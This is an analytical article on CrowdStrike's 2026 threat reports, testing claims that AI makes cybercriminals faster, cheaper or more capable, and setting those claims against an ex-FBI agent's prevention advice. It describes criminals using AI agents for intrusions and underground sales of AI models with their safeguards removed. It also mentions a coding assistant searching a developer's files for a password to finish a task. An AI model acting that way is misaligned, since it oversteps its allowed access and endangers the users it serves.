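# Does AI make cybercriminals faster or more capable? Reactions to CrowdStrike's 2026 Global Threat Report

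## CrowdStrike's February 2026 report and the question it raised

On 24 February 2026, the American security company CrowdStrike published its 2026 Global Threat Report, an annual survey of cyberattacks. It reported that groups known to use AI attacked far more often in 2025 than in 2024, and that criminals moved through victims' networks faster than in any earlier year. Some readers took this as proof that AI makes criminals faster, and others as proof that it makes them more capable, letting people with little skill do what once took an expert.

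Cawley (2026) focused on speed in *Cyber Attacks Are 65% Faster Because of AI*, an article about the findings for the news site Tech.co. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike 2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), a summary for IT buyers, opens instead with the claim that even less sophisticated attackers can now carry out complex attacks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, made both points in one sentence of *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds*, writing that attackers had become more effective and were also getting faster.

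### The company and its data

CrowdStrike sells protection against intrusions, mostly by subscription. Its main product, Falcon, uses a small program called a sensor, which customers install on their laptops and servers and which sends a record of activity back to the company. CrowdStrike also sells antivirus software, protection for cloud systems and user accounts, intelligence about attackers, a round-the-clock service that hunts for intruders, and help recovering from break-ins. On an earnings call on 3 June 2026, its founder and chief executive, George Kurtz, said it had nearly 100,000 business customers, including hundreds of the Fortune 500. Revenue for the quarter was $1.39 billion, according to MarketBeat's *CrowdStrike Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*.

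The company's first source of data is its sensors. Its hunting team, OverWatch, searches their records for signs of an intruder. According to IT Brief Australia, in the year to June 2026 the team narrowed more than seven trillion events a day to about 14 million daily leads and, eventually, about 36,000 customer alerts for the year. The second source is incident response, since the people who clean up after a break-in learn how it happened. The third is an intelligence team that follows attackers over time, reads the forums where criminals talk, and sometimes sets traps. After a large theft of login details in November 2025, for instance, its analysts deliberately left credentials in a public place and watched what the people who found them tried to do.

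By the end of 2025 the intelligence team was following 281 named groups, 24 of them new that year, along with 150 clusters of activity and emerging groups. The second word of each group's name shows the country or motive CrowdStrike attributes to it. A Panda works from China, a Bear from Russia and a Chollima from North Korea. A Spider is an eCrime group, the company's term for one that attacks for money and not on behalf of a state.

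The *Global Threat Report* collects a calendar year of this material. CrowdStrike subtitled the 58-page 2026 edition "Year of the Evasive Adversary" and gave most of the space to ransomware (criminals locking up a victim's files for payment), Chinese espionage, tampered software and cloud accounts. The chapter on attackers' use of AI takes up seven pages. Kurtz's foreword emphasizes AI instead, under the heading "The Age of the AI Adversary Begins".

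CrowdStrike counts only the attacks it can see, mainly those on organisations large or worried enough to buy its products. An intrusion at a small firm without its sensor may never be counted. The company also earns more when businesses fear intrusions. Eight pages at the back of the report list its products and services, and on the June call Kurtz told investors that AI was driving demand for them. That is a reason to judge the company's measurements separately from the language it uses to describe them.

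### How an intrusion unfolds

An intruder first needs a way in. One of the most common is phishing, which uses deceptive messages meant to make people give up passwords, money or access. Another is a flaw in the victim's software. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has disclosed or fixed it, so the victim has no patch to install.

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access to one machine and the move to another machine in the same network. Intruders move because what they want, such as customer records, backups and administrators' accounts, is usually on other machines. CrowdStrike treats breakout time as the defender's deadline, because an intruder whom the security team catches on the first machine has had little chance to do harm.

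Many intruders now do all this without malicious software. In these malware-free intrusions, they use stolen logins and ordinary tools, so antivirus software has no hostile program to find. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes an example involving Chatty Spider, a criminal group that mostly robs law firms. A member of the group persuaded an employee of an American firm to share control of a workstation through a standard remote-help feature. Less than three minutes later, the intruder tried to send files out with a common transfer program, but the firm's firewall blocked the transfer. The intruder then switched to an ordinary file-storage website and was trying to copy documents there about four minutes after getting in. OverWatch noticed before the copying finished.

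Kurtz cited this case in his foreword as a sign of how quickly attackers now work. The attack involved a persuasive person and everyday software, and CrowdStrike mentions no AI in its account. It had no breakout time because Chatty Spider takes only what it can reach from the first machine.

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system trained on text that can write prose and computer code. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of steps by itself. A criminal who asks a language model for a phishing message must still send it, read the replies and test any passwords that come back, but an agent can do those steps too. In 2025 CrowdStrike saw criminals use AI mostly for help with attacks they carried out themselves. Its analysts had evidence of some operations run through agents with little human oversight, but judged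 that attackers had not adopted these methods at scale.

### The main findings

CrowdStrike led with these figures for 2025:

- Attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% over 2024. The company gives this label to any group that it has seen using AI somewhere in its work, whether or not the group used AI in a particular attack.
- The average breakout time in eCrime intrusions fell to 29 minutes. The fastest took 27 seconds.
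- 82% of the intrusions and other threats it detected were malware-free, against 51% in 2020.
- Attackers exploited 42% more zero-days before public disclosure than in 2024.
- Intruders turned legitimate AI tools against their owners at more than 90 organisations, using them to generate commands for stealing logins and cryptocurrency.
- Intrusions by groups linked to China rose 38%. A North Korean group stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency, the largest single theft on record.

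The zero-day figure has caused some confusion. In both the report and a blog post published the same day, CrowdStrike (2026) gave 42% as the year-on-year increase in vulnerabilities exploited before disclosure. In its press release, however, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that attackers had exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before disclosure, which would be far more alarming.

The report contains support for both readings. Kurtz wrote in the foreword that AI "elevated less sophisticated threat actors and amplified the most advanced ones", which is a claim about ability. In the chapter on AI, the company's analysts wrote that AI's impact so far "primarily enhances established tactics, techniques, and procedures", and that attackers had used it to speed up and troubleshoot what they already did. They added that using AI successfully still tends to require technical proficiency. These statements are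 compatible, but a journalist who had room for only one would write a different article depending on which they chose.

### Faster, cheaper, more scalable, more capable

Part of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. CrowdStrike's general explainer *How do AI-powered cyberattacks work?* defines such attacks as ones that use AI to "automate, accelerate, or enhance" some phase of the work. Those three verbs describe quite different changes, and commentators switch between them.

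A hypothetical phishing gang of four sends fake invoices to company accounts departments. Three members pick the targets, write the messages and answer the replies. Only the fourth, a trained technician, knows how to use a stolen password to get into the rest of a company's network.

Being faster means taking less time for each step. The gang used to need an hour of reading and writing to produce a convincing message to one company, and with a language model it needs five minutes. The gang is faster even if it attacks the same number of companies as before.

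Cheaper means less money or labour per attack. For example, a gang that used to pay a translator for its French invoices now pays nobody. Criminals certainly use AI this way. CrowdStrike found a criminal group, Renaissance Spider, using it to translate bait into Ukrainian. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap that changes everything for business* (2026) describes research in which AI agents probed and broke into systems for a few dollars a time, though the agents did worse and the cost doubled under more realistic conditions.

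More scalable means more targets per person. The same four people now write to three thousand companies a week instead of sixty. Speed and low cost make scaling possible but don't guarantee it. If every stolen password still has to wait for the one technician, the gang will send fifty times as many messages but rob hardly any more companies.

"More capable" has two senses. In the first, a novice can do what only experts could do before. One of the three untrained members uses an AI agent and a stolen password to get through the victim's network without the technician's help. The gang's best attack is no better than it was last year, but any of the four members can now carry it out, and perhaps so can a stranger who never had a technician to call on. Researchers call this "uplift", meaning what a person can do with AI beyond what they could do without it.

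In the second sense, AI lets an expert do something nobody could do before. The technician uses it to break in by a route that no attacker had found, and defenders have no experience with anything like it.

Each of these requires different evidence. Attacks can double in number and breakout times can halve without any criminal becoming more skilled. To show that novices have become more capable, an investigator has to know something about the attacker, ideally what that person could do unaided. To show that experts have become more capable, the investigator needs an attack without precedent. The 89% figure and the 29-minute breakout time don't show either change by themselves.

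The distinction between speed and capability blurs when a defence depends on a person noticing an alarm and acting on it, as many do. An intrusion that finishes before anyone has read the alarm may succeed where the same intrusion, done slowly, would have failed. For the victim, the attack has become more powerful, even though the intruder has learned nothing new.

### Who said what, February to December 2026

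Three people represent the main positions. Scott Augenbaum, a retired FBI agent, managed the bureau's Cyber Task Force Program and later gave more than a thousand briefings on cybercrime, according to the bookseller Abbey's page for his book *The Secret to Cybersecurity*. He said that AI makes cybercrime faster, cheaper and more scalable but not smarter. "Smarter" could mean more capable in either sense. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on tracking and countering attackers, described old methods at new speed, which suggests that attackers are not more capable in the second sense but may be in the first. Kurtz has gone furthest, saying outright that AI makes them more capable in the first sense. Kurtz and Meyers, at least, changed their emphasis during the year as the AI systems improved and new cases came in.

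- 24 February: Meyers called breakout time "the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed" and spoke of an "AI arms race".
- 25 February: the Australian news site behind Cyber Daily's *CrowdStrike says cyber criminals are rapidly adopting AI for cyber crime* (2026) told its readers that attackers were using AI to "supercharge their capabilities".
- 8 April: Kurtz predicted more attacks, the discovery of flaws that nobody had found before, and less time to repair them, in remarks that open 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike CEO warns AI will trigger explosion of cyber attacks* (2026).
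- 3 June: on the earnings call, weeks after Anthropic had introduced Mythos, a model with strong abilities in finding software flaws, Kurtz said that "any human or agent" could now wage serious attacks. He warned that attackers could use such models to "democratize destruction".
- 14 July: researchers said that the barriers keeping criminals from adopting AI, such as high costs and restricted access, were starting to fall, in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).
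- 3 August: CrowdStrike (2026) published a follow-up, its *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, and Meyers declared AI "embedded in modern adversary operations".
- Early September: at CrowdStrike's conference in Las Vegas, Kurtz said that every attacker now had the capabilities of a nation-state. He also declared that "breakout time is over" as a useful measure, as quoted in CRN's *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026).
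- September: Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, said AI was "taking actors to the next level". In the same remarks, which appear in CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*, he held that basic precautions would still stop the attacks.
- 23 November: Knutsson (2026), in *FBI warns AI hackers can breach systems in under 3 hours*, reported an FBI warning about ARTEX, an open-source AI agent framework for security testing that criminals had been using for intrusions since about August. In some attacks they gained privileged access in under three hours.
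- 7 December: Meyers told Derek B. Johnson of CyberScoop that AI was largely "just doing what we already know". The occasion was *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (2026), Johnson's account of a lone attacker who broke into three organisations within five days in October. Meyers found that case "a little bit more concerning", because the attacker had guided the AI agents by hand and improved the attack between one victim and the next.

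## What the 89% figure counts and how it was reported

CrowdStrike gave the 89% figure four times in its February report without explaining how it was calculated. In the fullest version, its analysts added that most groups that took up AI attacked more often than in 2024. They did not name or count these groups, or give the total number of attacks in either year. They also did not say how much a group had to use AI to be included, so a gang that once translated a message with a chatbot might count the same as one that uses AI every day. The only note on method is on the download page, where CrowdStrike cited "proprietary threat intelligence gathered in 2025".

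### Attacks by groups that use AI

CrowdStrike applies the AI-enabled label to groups rather than individual attacks, so the 89% increase can include attacks in which AI played no part. Suppose a gang carries out 100 attacks in 2024 and 189 in 2025, and uses AI in only 20 of the 2025 attacks. Attacks by this AI-enabled adversary have risen 89%. Even if those 20 attacks would have been impossible without AI, the gang's attacks would still have risen 69% without it, from 100 to 169.

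Counting only the attacks that involved AI would give a different answer, which would depend on how often the gang used AI in 2024. If it used AI in five attacks that year, such attacks quadrupled, but if it used AI in 20, they didn't increase.

The real share of attacks involving AI could be much higher than in this example. A gang that uses AI to write its tools or pick its victims may benefit in all 189 attacks, including those where investigators find no trace of AI. The 89% figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for AI's contribution.

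A chart in the February report is the best clue to how CrowdStrike counts. It shows the change in incidents between 2024 and 2025 for each of four groups that the company had seen using AI.

| Group | What it does | AI use that CrowdStrike saw | Change in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punk Spider | Ransomware | Running scripts written by AI models | +134% |
| Famous Chollima | Places North Koreans in remote jobs under false identities | Faking personas, doing the programming work | +109% |
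| Renaissance Spider | Crime against Ukrainian speakers | Translating bait | +88% |
| Fancy Bear | Russian state espionage | Malware that asks a language model for commands | +16% |

The chart "AI threats across the kill chain" (the sequence of stages in an attack) almost certainly counts all of Punk Spider's intrusions, although its title suggests that it shows only attacks involving AI. Its percentage for the group matches the one in CrowdStrike's separate chapter on ransomware, which reports 198 intrusions by Punk Spider in 2025, an increase of 134%. That implies about 85 in 2024. CrowdStrike didn't say how many of the 198 involved AI-written scripts.

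AI probably contributed more to the rise for some groups than for others. Famous Chollima has used it to invent job applicants, manage several accounts at once and do the work its people were hired for, so AI may well have helped it hold more jobs. AI probably helped Fancy Bear much less. In mid-2025 the group sent Ukrainian government bodies a program called LameHug, which got its instructions from a language model. CrowdStrike's analysts judged LameHug not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than ordinary malware, and thought the group was experimenting. Fancy Bear's other attacks that year are included in the same chart.

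A few busy groups can also dominate the total. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), Famous Chollima accounted for 44% of the intrusions CrowdStrike saw at technology companies in the year to June 2026. If a group that active doubles its activity, the combined figure can jump even when most other groups using AI have barely changed theirs.

### What would show that AI caused the rise

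The most useful comparison would be with groups that did not use AI. If their attacks also rose 89%, AI would explain little or none of the increase. CrowdStrike didn't publish that figure, but it gave some rough substitutes. In 2025, intrusions by groups linked to China rose 38%, and intrusions by attackers who deliberately target cloud systems rose 37%, though both categories include some AI users. According to the August report, all intrusions rose about 4% in the year to June 2026, after a 27% rise the year before. Those two rates aren't strictly comparable, because CrowdStrike had widened its count to include automated attacks as well as those a person carries out by hand. Still, both are far below 89%, so attacks by the groups labelled AI-enabled probably did grow faster than the rest.

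That doesn't mean AI made them grow, because an 89% rise is not unusual for one category in the company's data. Incidents involving fake CAPTCHAs, which imitate "prove you are human" tests to trick people into installing malware, rose 563% in 2025. Criminal activity in the cloud rose 171% in the year to June 2026, and intrusions that began with a deceptive phone call doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Attackers switch methods and gangs grow and decline, so some categories rise sharply even when the total barely changes.

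Groups that attack more often are also more likely to get the label, because CrowdStrike has to catch a group using AI before labeling it. Suppose two gangs each use AI in one attack out of fifty, but one makes 10 attacks in a year and the other makes 200. Analysts who examine every attack have about an 18% chance of finding AI in the small gang's work and a 98% chance of finding it in the large gang's. The large gang is therefore much more likely to join the AI-enabled list, even if AI made no difference to either gang. A list built this way will tend to contain groups that have recently grown.

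The list of groups also has to stay the same in both years. Suppose nineteen groups each make ten attacks a year. Ten of them use AI in 2024, and all nineteen use it in 2025. Attacks by AI-using groups rise from 100 to 190, although no group is attacking more. Counting all nineteen groups in both years would show no change.

CrowdStrike's chart follows the same four groups through both years, and its statement that most adopters increased their attacks also compares each group with its own earlier activity. But CrowdStrike never said whether the overall 89% figure is based on a fixed list of groups.

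Finally, any reading of the count should allow for CrowdStrike getting better at detecting AI use. Its analysts linked two ransomware programs to AI because both had encryption flaws typical of code from WormGPT, a model without the usual safeguards. An analyst who didn't know about those flaws would have missed the connection. If the list of groups known to use AI grows each year, this learning raises the number of attacks credited to them even when criminals' habits stay the same.

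CrowdStrike could also see more attacks in general after it extended its threat-hunting service to data from other companies' security products during 2025. It acknowledged that its own hunting efforts had contributed to the increase in the cloud figure, but it did not add a similar caveat to the 89% figure.

### How the figures changed in the retelling

CrowdStrike itself was the first to change the wording. It wrote "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%" under the headline of its February press release, applying "AI-enabled" to the attacks rather than the attackers. The text below went back to "AI-enabled adversaries".

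Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* also opens by claiming that the number of AI-enabled cyberattacks had nearly doubled, though its next paragraph has the correct wording. The article draws on a media briefing that Meyers gave before publication, but it also quotes the report and his "AI arms race" line from the press release, so it dates from 24 February 2026 or shortly afterwards.

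ASIS International reported an 89% increase in "attacks where the attackers leveraged AI". Most people would take this to mean that the attackers used AI in those attacks, though it could also loosely describe attacks by people who use AI in general. In the invented example above, the first reading would turn 20 attacks into 189.

The 89% figure compares 2025 with 2024. In August, CrowdStrike repeated it in the *Threat Hunting Report*, which otherwise covers July 2025 to June 2026. The next day, ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, wrote in its summary, *CrowdStrike Says AI Has Become Both a Weapon and a Target* (2026), that "AI-enabled malicious activity" had risen 89% "over the past year", as if the figure covered the previous twelve months.

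The confusion over the 42% figure for zero-days is easier to settle. It was a growth rate in the report but a share of all flaws in the press release, and the press release was almost certainly wrong. Shilovsky (2026), in *CrowdStrike report*, put the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2025 at about 48,200. If attackers had exploited 42% of those before disclosure, there would have been more than 20,000 zero-days that year, but CrowdStrike wrote of "dozens" in its February report. It also described the 42% as a year-on-year increase when it returned to the subject in August.

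Coverage of another August figure also added a connection to AI. CrowdStrike looked at attacks on flaws with a published proof of concept, a working demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it observed took place within 48 hours of that publication. Shilovsky reported this as 88% of vulnerabilities and attributed the speed largely to AI. ThaiCERT wrote that attackers weaponized 88% of discovered vulnerabilities "through AI" within 48 hours. CrowdStrike's analysts expected AI to shorten the time further, but they wrote that the pattern "predates the widespread integration of frontier AI into vulnerability research".

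### Two later figures that measure something else

In its August report, CrowdStrike also found that AI agents now trigger "leads" at 2.5 times the rate that people do. Leads are pieces of activity that the company's hunters might need to look at more closely, and many turn out to be harmless, so this figure doesn't measure AI attacks.

In its press release, CrowdStrike said instead that leads from agents "grew at 2.5x the rate" of leads from people. If agents trigger 250 leads for every 100 that people trigger, the ratio is 2.5 to 1. But if leads from people grow by 10% and leads from agents grow by 25%, leads from agents have grown 2.5 times as fast and may still be a small minority.

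ThaiCERT reported a ratio of levels, with 2.5 AI signals for every human one. That was probably the right reading, although the press release differs. On the report's web page, CrowdStrike compared the two rates directly and didn't mention growth. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate* (2026) also gives a ratio of levels and dates it to the first quarter of 2026.

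The more serious misunderstanding is about who owns the agents, most of which belong to CrowdStrike's customers. ThaiCERT put the ratio beside the 89% in a paragraph about AI as a weapon, where it looks like a count of attackers' agents. Shilovsky, who interviewed Meyers for the security news site SecurityBrief, connected the ratio to the spread of coding assistants and other AI tools on company computers. CrowdStrike's blog post on the findings likewise blamed "widespread AI adoption" among customers, and said it had become harder to tell malicious activity from expected AI behaviour. For example, a coding assistant that searches a developer's files for a password to finish a task may look a lot like an attacker trying to steal one.

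Some of these agents may have been working for an intruder, but CrowdStrike didn't publish a breakdown. In any case, a lead is weak evidence of an attack. CrowdStrike's totals for the year work out to roughly one customer alert for every 140,000 leads.

In December, Kurtz gave a figure that does concern AI use in attacks. Thoelcke (2026), in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*, reported his statement on the American business channel CNBC that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. Many readers thought they were getting this kind of number in February. It counts attacks instead of attackers and gives a share instead of a growth rate.

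Even so, the "almost half" figure can't be compared with the 89% to show a trend. The gang in the invented example increased its attacks by 89% while using AI in about 11% of them, and another gang might use AI in every attack without attacking any more often. To show that the share is rising, Kurtz would need the same measurement for an earlier month. He would also need to explain what "AI-assisted" covers. It might include both attacks in which an agent broke into a network by itself and attacks that began with a phishing email a chatbot had tidied up. If both count, the figure shows that AI has become a common tool among the attackers CrowdStrike sees, but gives very little indication of how much it helps them.

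### A company with something to sell and something to show

Kurtz gave the "almost half" figure in an interview that also covered CrowdStrike's results. Thoelcke reported that quarterly revenue had risen 28% to $1.58 billion and that the share price had more than doubled since January. Kurtz himself has linked the company's growth to AI. *CrowdStrike Is 'Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer' For AI Era* (Alspach, 2026) quotes him telling analysts in August that CrowdStrike had seen growth "measured by ARR" (annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions) since the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model. In October Kurtz warned that newly discovered software flaws would set off a wave of break-ins, and CrowdStrike's share price rose at once. *CrowdStrike's CEO Says a Wave of Cyber Attacks Are Coming* (Ehsan, 2026) asked whether investors were responding to a real threat or to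 a vendor's sales pitch.

The report could both help CrowdStrike sell protection and be accurate. CrowdStrike's sensors and its work after break-ins give it information that few outsiders can see, such as which scripts an intruder ran and in what order. Police often learn of an attack only if the victim reports it, and academic researchers rarely get inside a company's network. Ignoring CrowdStrike's evidence because the company sells protection would exclude some of the best evidence available.

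CrowdStrike's analysts have also published findings that don't help it sell its products. They called LameHug unimpressive and reported that intrusions overall had risen only about 4%. CSO Online's *The rise of the evasive adversary* (2026), based partly on Meyers's remarks to reporters, noted that the number of attacking groups had not grown any faster in 2025, despite talk of AI making it easier for newcomers to start. CrowdStrike's commercial interest shows more in which numbers it emphasizes and how loosely it words them than in any sign that it made them up.

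Outsiders can't check the 89% figure. CrowdStrike could let them do so without identifying any customers, but it would need to publish the list of AI-enabled groups, the date it first saw each one use AI, and the number of attacks by those groups and by everyone else in each of the two years.

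## The view that AI makes cybercrime faster and cheaper but not smarter

Scott Augenbaum told the American news channel Newsmax that AI makes cybercrime faster, cheaper and more scalable, but not smarter. He bases this view on the victims he has met, so it doesn't depend on whether CrowdStrike's 89% figure is sound. His reasons have to be taken from longer talks and interviews, mostly from 2024 and 2025, in which he was explaining how people get robbed and mentioned AI only in passing.

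### An FBI career spent with victims

Augenbaum joined the FBI in 1988 as a file clerk on $5 an hour and became a special agent in 1994. By 1998 he was handling computer crime in Syracuse, New York, because none of his colleagues had his "advanced computer skills", which he jokes meant he could use AOL, then a popular internet service. He tells the story in SecureTalk's podcast interview *Navigating cyber threats* (2024). When he moved to FBI headquarters in 2003, friends told him that technology would solve cybercrime by 2007. He later led a computer intrusion squad in Nashville and retired in January 2018, according to his publisher's biography, Forefront Books' *Scott E. Augenbaum*. He now gives talks and training on prevention.

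His talks are built around four "truths", which he says he learned from interviewing more than 1,000 victims. Immersive's *The Four Truths of Cybercrime* (2025), a security training company's summary of a conversation with him, lists them:

1. Nobody expects to be a victim.
2. Getting stolen money or data back is nearly impossible.
3. The criminals probably won't be caught, because most of them work from abroad.
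4. Most cybercrime is preventable.

Ten minutes before one recording, Augenbaum spoke by phone with a man who had just lost $5 million to "pig butchering", a fraud in which a stranger befriends the victim online and recommends a fake investment. The man put in $2.5 million and saw his supposed balance rise to $100 million. He put in another $2.5 million after the fraudsters told him it would probably bring the balance to $300 million. The money went into a cryptocurrency wallet and disappeared. Augenbaum blamed a Chinese criminal organisation in Southeast Asia, which the FBI had little hope of reaching, and he still hadn't convinced the man that it was a scam.

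If the police can rarely recover the money or arrest the thief, people can only rely on prevention, which they neglect because they don't expect to be robbed. The claim that most of these crimes are preventable is important to the argument about AI because, when a simple habit would have stopped a fraud, it makes little difference whether a person or a language model wrote the messages.

In another podcast, Cyber Crime Junkies' *FBI vs Cyber Crime. EXCLUSIVE Scott Augenbaum Interview*, Augenbaum put "most" at 90 to 95% of crimes and said he could nearly always tell a caller what would have prevented the loss. The figure is an experienced investigator's impression, and he gave no count to support it. It is based on people who sought out a specialist in prevention, and almost any theft looks avoidable once someone has explained how it worked. His view would still hold if the figure were much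 lower, as long as familiar tricks accounted for most of the crimes.

### What he tells people to do

Augenbaum advises people and small businesses to start by listing every account that would cause serious harm in a thief's hands, such as email, payroll, accounting and cloud storage. He says each account then needs its own password of 12 to 15 characters and two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. According to CRN's *Ex-FBI Agent On Cyberattacks*, he told a trade audience that whether a customer uses two-factor authentication is the "No. 1 indicator" of who will become a victim.

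The rest of the advice is about social engineering, which he defines as tricking people into doing things they normally wouldn't. He warns that it comes by text message, phone call and workplace chat as well as email. He wants training repeated and fitted to people's jobs, because a 15-minute quiz once a year changes nothing. He also finds that employees listen more closely when he offers to keep their families safe than when he offers to protect the company.

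Augenbaum sometimes overstates what passwords can do. On *Cyber Crime Junkies* he said that strong, separate passwords and two-factor authentication would deal with the same 90 to 95% of cases. They wouldn't have helped the man who lost $5 million, because he sent the money himself. Augenbaum was more careful on *SecureTalk*, where he said these measures don't stop business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get someone to make a payment. He added that even people who use two-factor authentication aren't safe.

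Companies pay Augenbaum to teach security habits, so he has a commercial reason to describe a threat that habits can stop, just as CrowdStrike has one to describe a threat that calls for its software. He says he gives as many free talks as paid ones, and he often gives away the audio version of his book. He wants to combine his training with antivirus software and identity-theft protection because, he says, everyone eventually clicks on a bad link.

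### Why familiar crimes need familiar defences

The reasoning behind "faster but not smarter" can be set out in three steps:

1. Most cybercrimes succeed because the criminal has a working password or because somebody trusts the wrong person.
2. AI improves the delivery of these tricks. It writes better messages, imitates voices and reaches more people, but the criminal still needs the password or the trust.
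3. A defence that protects the password, or checks whether the trust is deserved, therefore works as well against AI as it did before.

CrowdStrike's own data give the first step some support. If 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, many intruders were probably using stolen logins, though an intruder can also enter through a software flaw and then use ordinary tools. *AI-powered cyberattacks fuel 'Black October' fears* (Knutsson, 2026) gives a more direct example. It describes Microsoft's findings on automated attacks that gained access to cloud systems in under three hours. The attackers got in by password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. The automation was fast, but the method is old, and a unique password with a second factor would normally defeat it.

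An opinion article in Cyber Daily argues that a polished message produced in thirty seconds may be worth more to criminals than an exotic technical attack that works one time in ten. Augenbaum made much the same point in 2024, when he said AI was "really giving the bad guys an edge" and immediately added that all they needed was a stolen username and password.

Speed matters least in the third step. A faster attack can beat a defence that relies on someone answering an alarm, but Augenbaum's precautions are in place before the attack begins. If an account requires a second factor, a stolen password alone won't open it, however quickly the intruder tries it.

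But some old habits no longer work. For years, trainers told people to look for clumsy spelling and odd phrasing, but language models write fluently. Voices are no longer reliable either. Sharon Brightwell, a retired music teacher in Florida, answered a call from an unfamiliar number and heard what she took to be her child crying. "You know your child's voice," she told AARP, an American organisation for older people. Every expert AARP consulted still said that people don't have to outsmart the technology, but should pause and be suspicious of offers that sound too good. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, who runs the security company Pindrop, said that people can no longer trust their eyes and ears and have to verify instead. That can mean hanging up and calling the child on a number the parent already has.

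So the argument holds for defences that verify who is making a request, but not for those that rely on spotting a fake. Both kinds are decades old, and a company that mainly trains staff to spot fakes will need to change that training.

### Others who have taken this view

Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, expressed a similar view seven weeks before CrowdStrike's report. Sabin (2026) collected readers' predictions for the year in the Axios newsletter *Future of Cybersecurity* on 6 January. Larson expected more breaches, "not because AI makes attackers smarter, but because it makes organizations overconfident". Others on the list expected much more from attackers, including Nick Schneider, chief executive of the security company Arctic Wolf, who predicted coordinated operations run by AI that could adapt in real time.

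Larson blamed overconfidence, meaning that organisations have thought about being attacked and believe they are covered. The victims Augenbaum usually describes never thought about it, but he meets overconfident ones too. He says that when he tells business owners what would have saved them, they answer that their IT contractor had told them they were safe, or that they had passed an audit. Larson's single sentence doesn't explain what would make organisations overconfident or how to tell an overconfident victim from an unlucky one, so even a year with many breaches can't confirm her claim.

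Several writers reached similar conclusions after February. *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat security conference in August found AI was adding speed and scale without replacing the methods defenders already face. In October the security expert Morgan Wright called human scepticism the strongest defence against AI phishing and cloned voices (Casiano, *The best defense against high-tech AI scams is low-tech skepticism, expert warns*, 2026). CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers also sees old methods in most attacks, though he worries more than Augenbaum does about the speed.

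Not everyone who agrees that AI-assisted attackers use old methods also thinks their attacks are no smarter. Sandle (2026), in *With AI-powered cyberattacks accelerating, defenders must adapt*, expected familiar attacks to come faster, "more intelligently" and with far less human involvement. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*, reported on a study by the security company ReliaQuest which found that AI also makes attacks harder to notice, an effect Augenbaum did not mention. This weakens any defence that relies on noticing an attack, though not necessarily others, such as passwords.

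### When the tool supplies the skill

A criminal may not need to be any smarter if the software can work out the steps, just as a driver with satellite navigation can find an address without knowing the streets. The untrained members of the phishing gang imagined earlier would be no cleverer after buying a good AI agent, but they could get through a company's network without their technician. The claim that AI doesn't make criminals smarter could therefore be true of them without making the company any safer.

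Such tools were getting easier to find in 2026. In June, Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon described a rapidly growing criminal market for them (Muncaster, 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*). Axios found underground sellers offering AI models with their safeguards removed, along with AI-powered hacking services. In October, CrowdStrike warned that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous over the next 12 months (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*).

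Augenbaum's best reply is that criminals could already buy skill. When the host of *Cyber Crime Junkies* remarked that a criminal no longer needs technical ability, only bad intent, Augenbaum agreed and gave the example of a job offer he had received by text the day before. The sender moves the conversation to a messaging app, then asks the applicant to enter a Social Security number and bank details on a form, none of which takes technical expertise. For more complicated crimes, he said, people can buy ready-made tools from other criminals, known as "crimeware as a service". On this account, AI is another source of skill. It lets more people attempt the crime, which he would call scale, but victims can defend themselves in the same way whoever the attacker is.

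This is a good answer about defence, but it partly weakens the claim about capability, because a novice who gets an expert's skill from AI has become more capable. Augenbaum can accept this and still be right that two-factor authentication would keep the novice out. His view is much stronger as advice to victims than as a claim about what criminals can do.

Augenbaum's view also depends on which victims he has in mind. He says he doesn't worry about large organisations, and he thinks mainly of families and small firms, where the thief often needs only a login or a bank transfer. At the large companies CrowdStrike protects, a login may be only the start, because someone still has to find the valuable files. An AI agent could do that work in place of a skilled person.

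Some attacks also get around the basic precautions. On *SecureTalk*, Augenbaum discussed the 2022 theft of customers' encrypted password vaults from LastPass, a company that stores passwords. The attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an engineer's home computer and recorded his master password as he typed it, after he had passed the second-factor check. Longer master passwords made the stolen vaults harder to decrypt, but customers couldn't have prevented the break-in. Augenbaum called the attack highly coordinated and said getting into that kind of infrastructure was "really, really difficult".

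If AI makes difficult attacks cheap, the share of crime that simple habits can prevent will fall. Suppose these habits can prevent 95 of every 100 crimes. If AI doubles both the easy crimes they prevent and the difficult ones they don't, the share stays at 95%. If it doubles the easy crimes but multiplies the difficult ones by 20, there are 190 easy crimes and 100 difficult ones, and the share drops to about 66%. The habits would still work as well against the easy crimes, but a person who follows all of them would face 20 times as many attacks that the habits can't stop.

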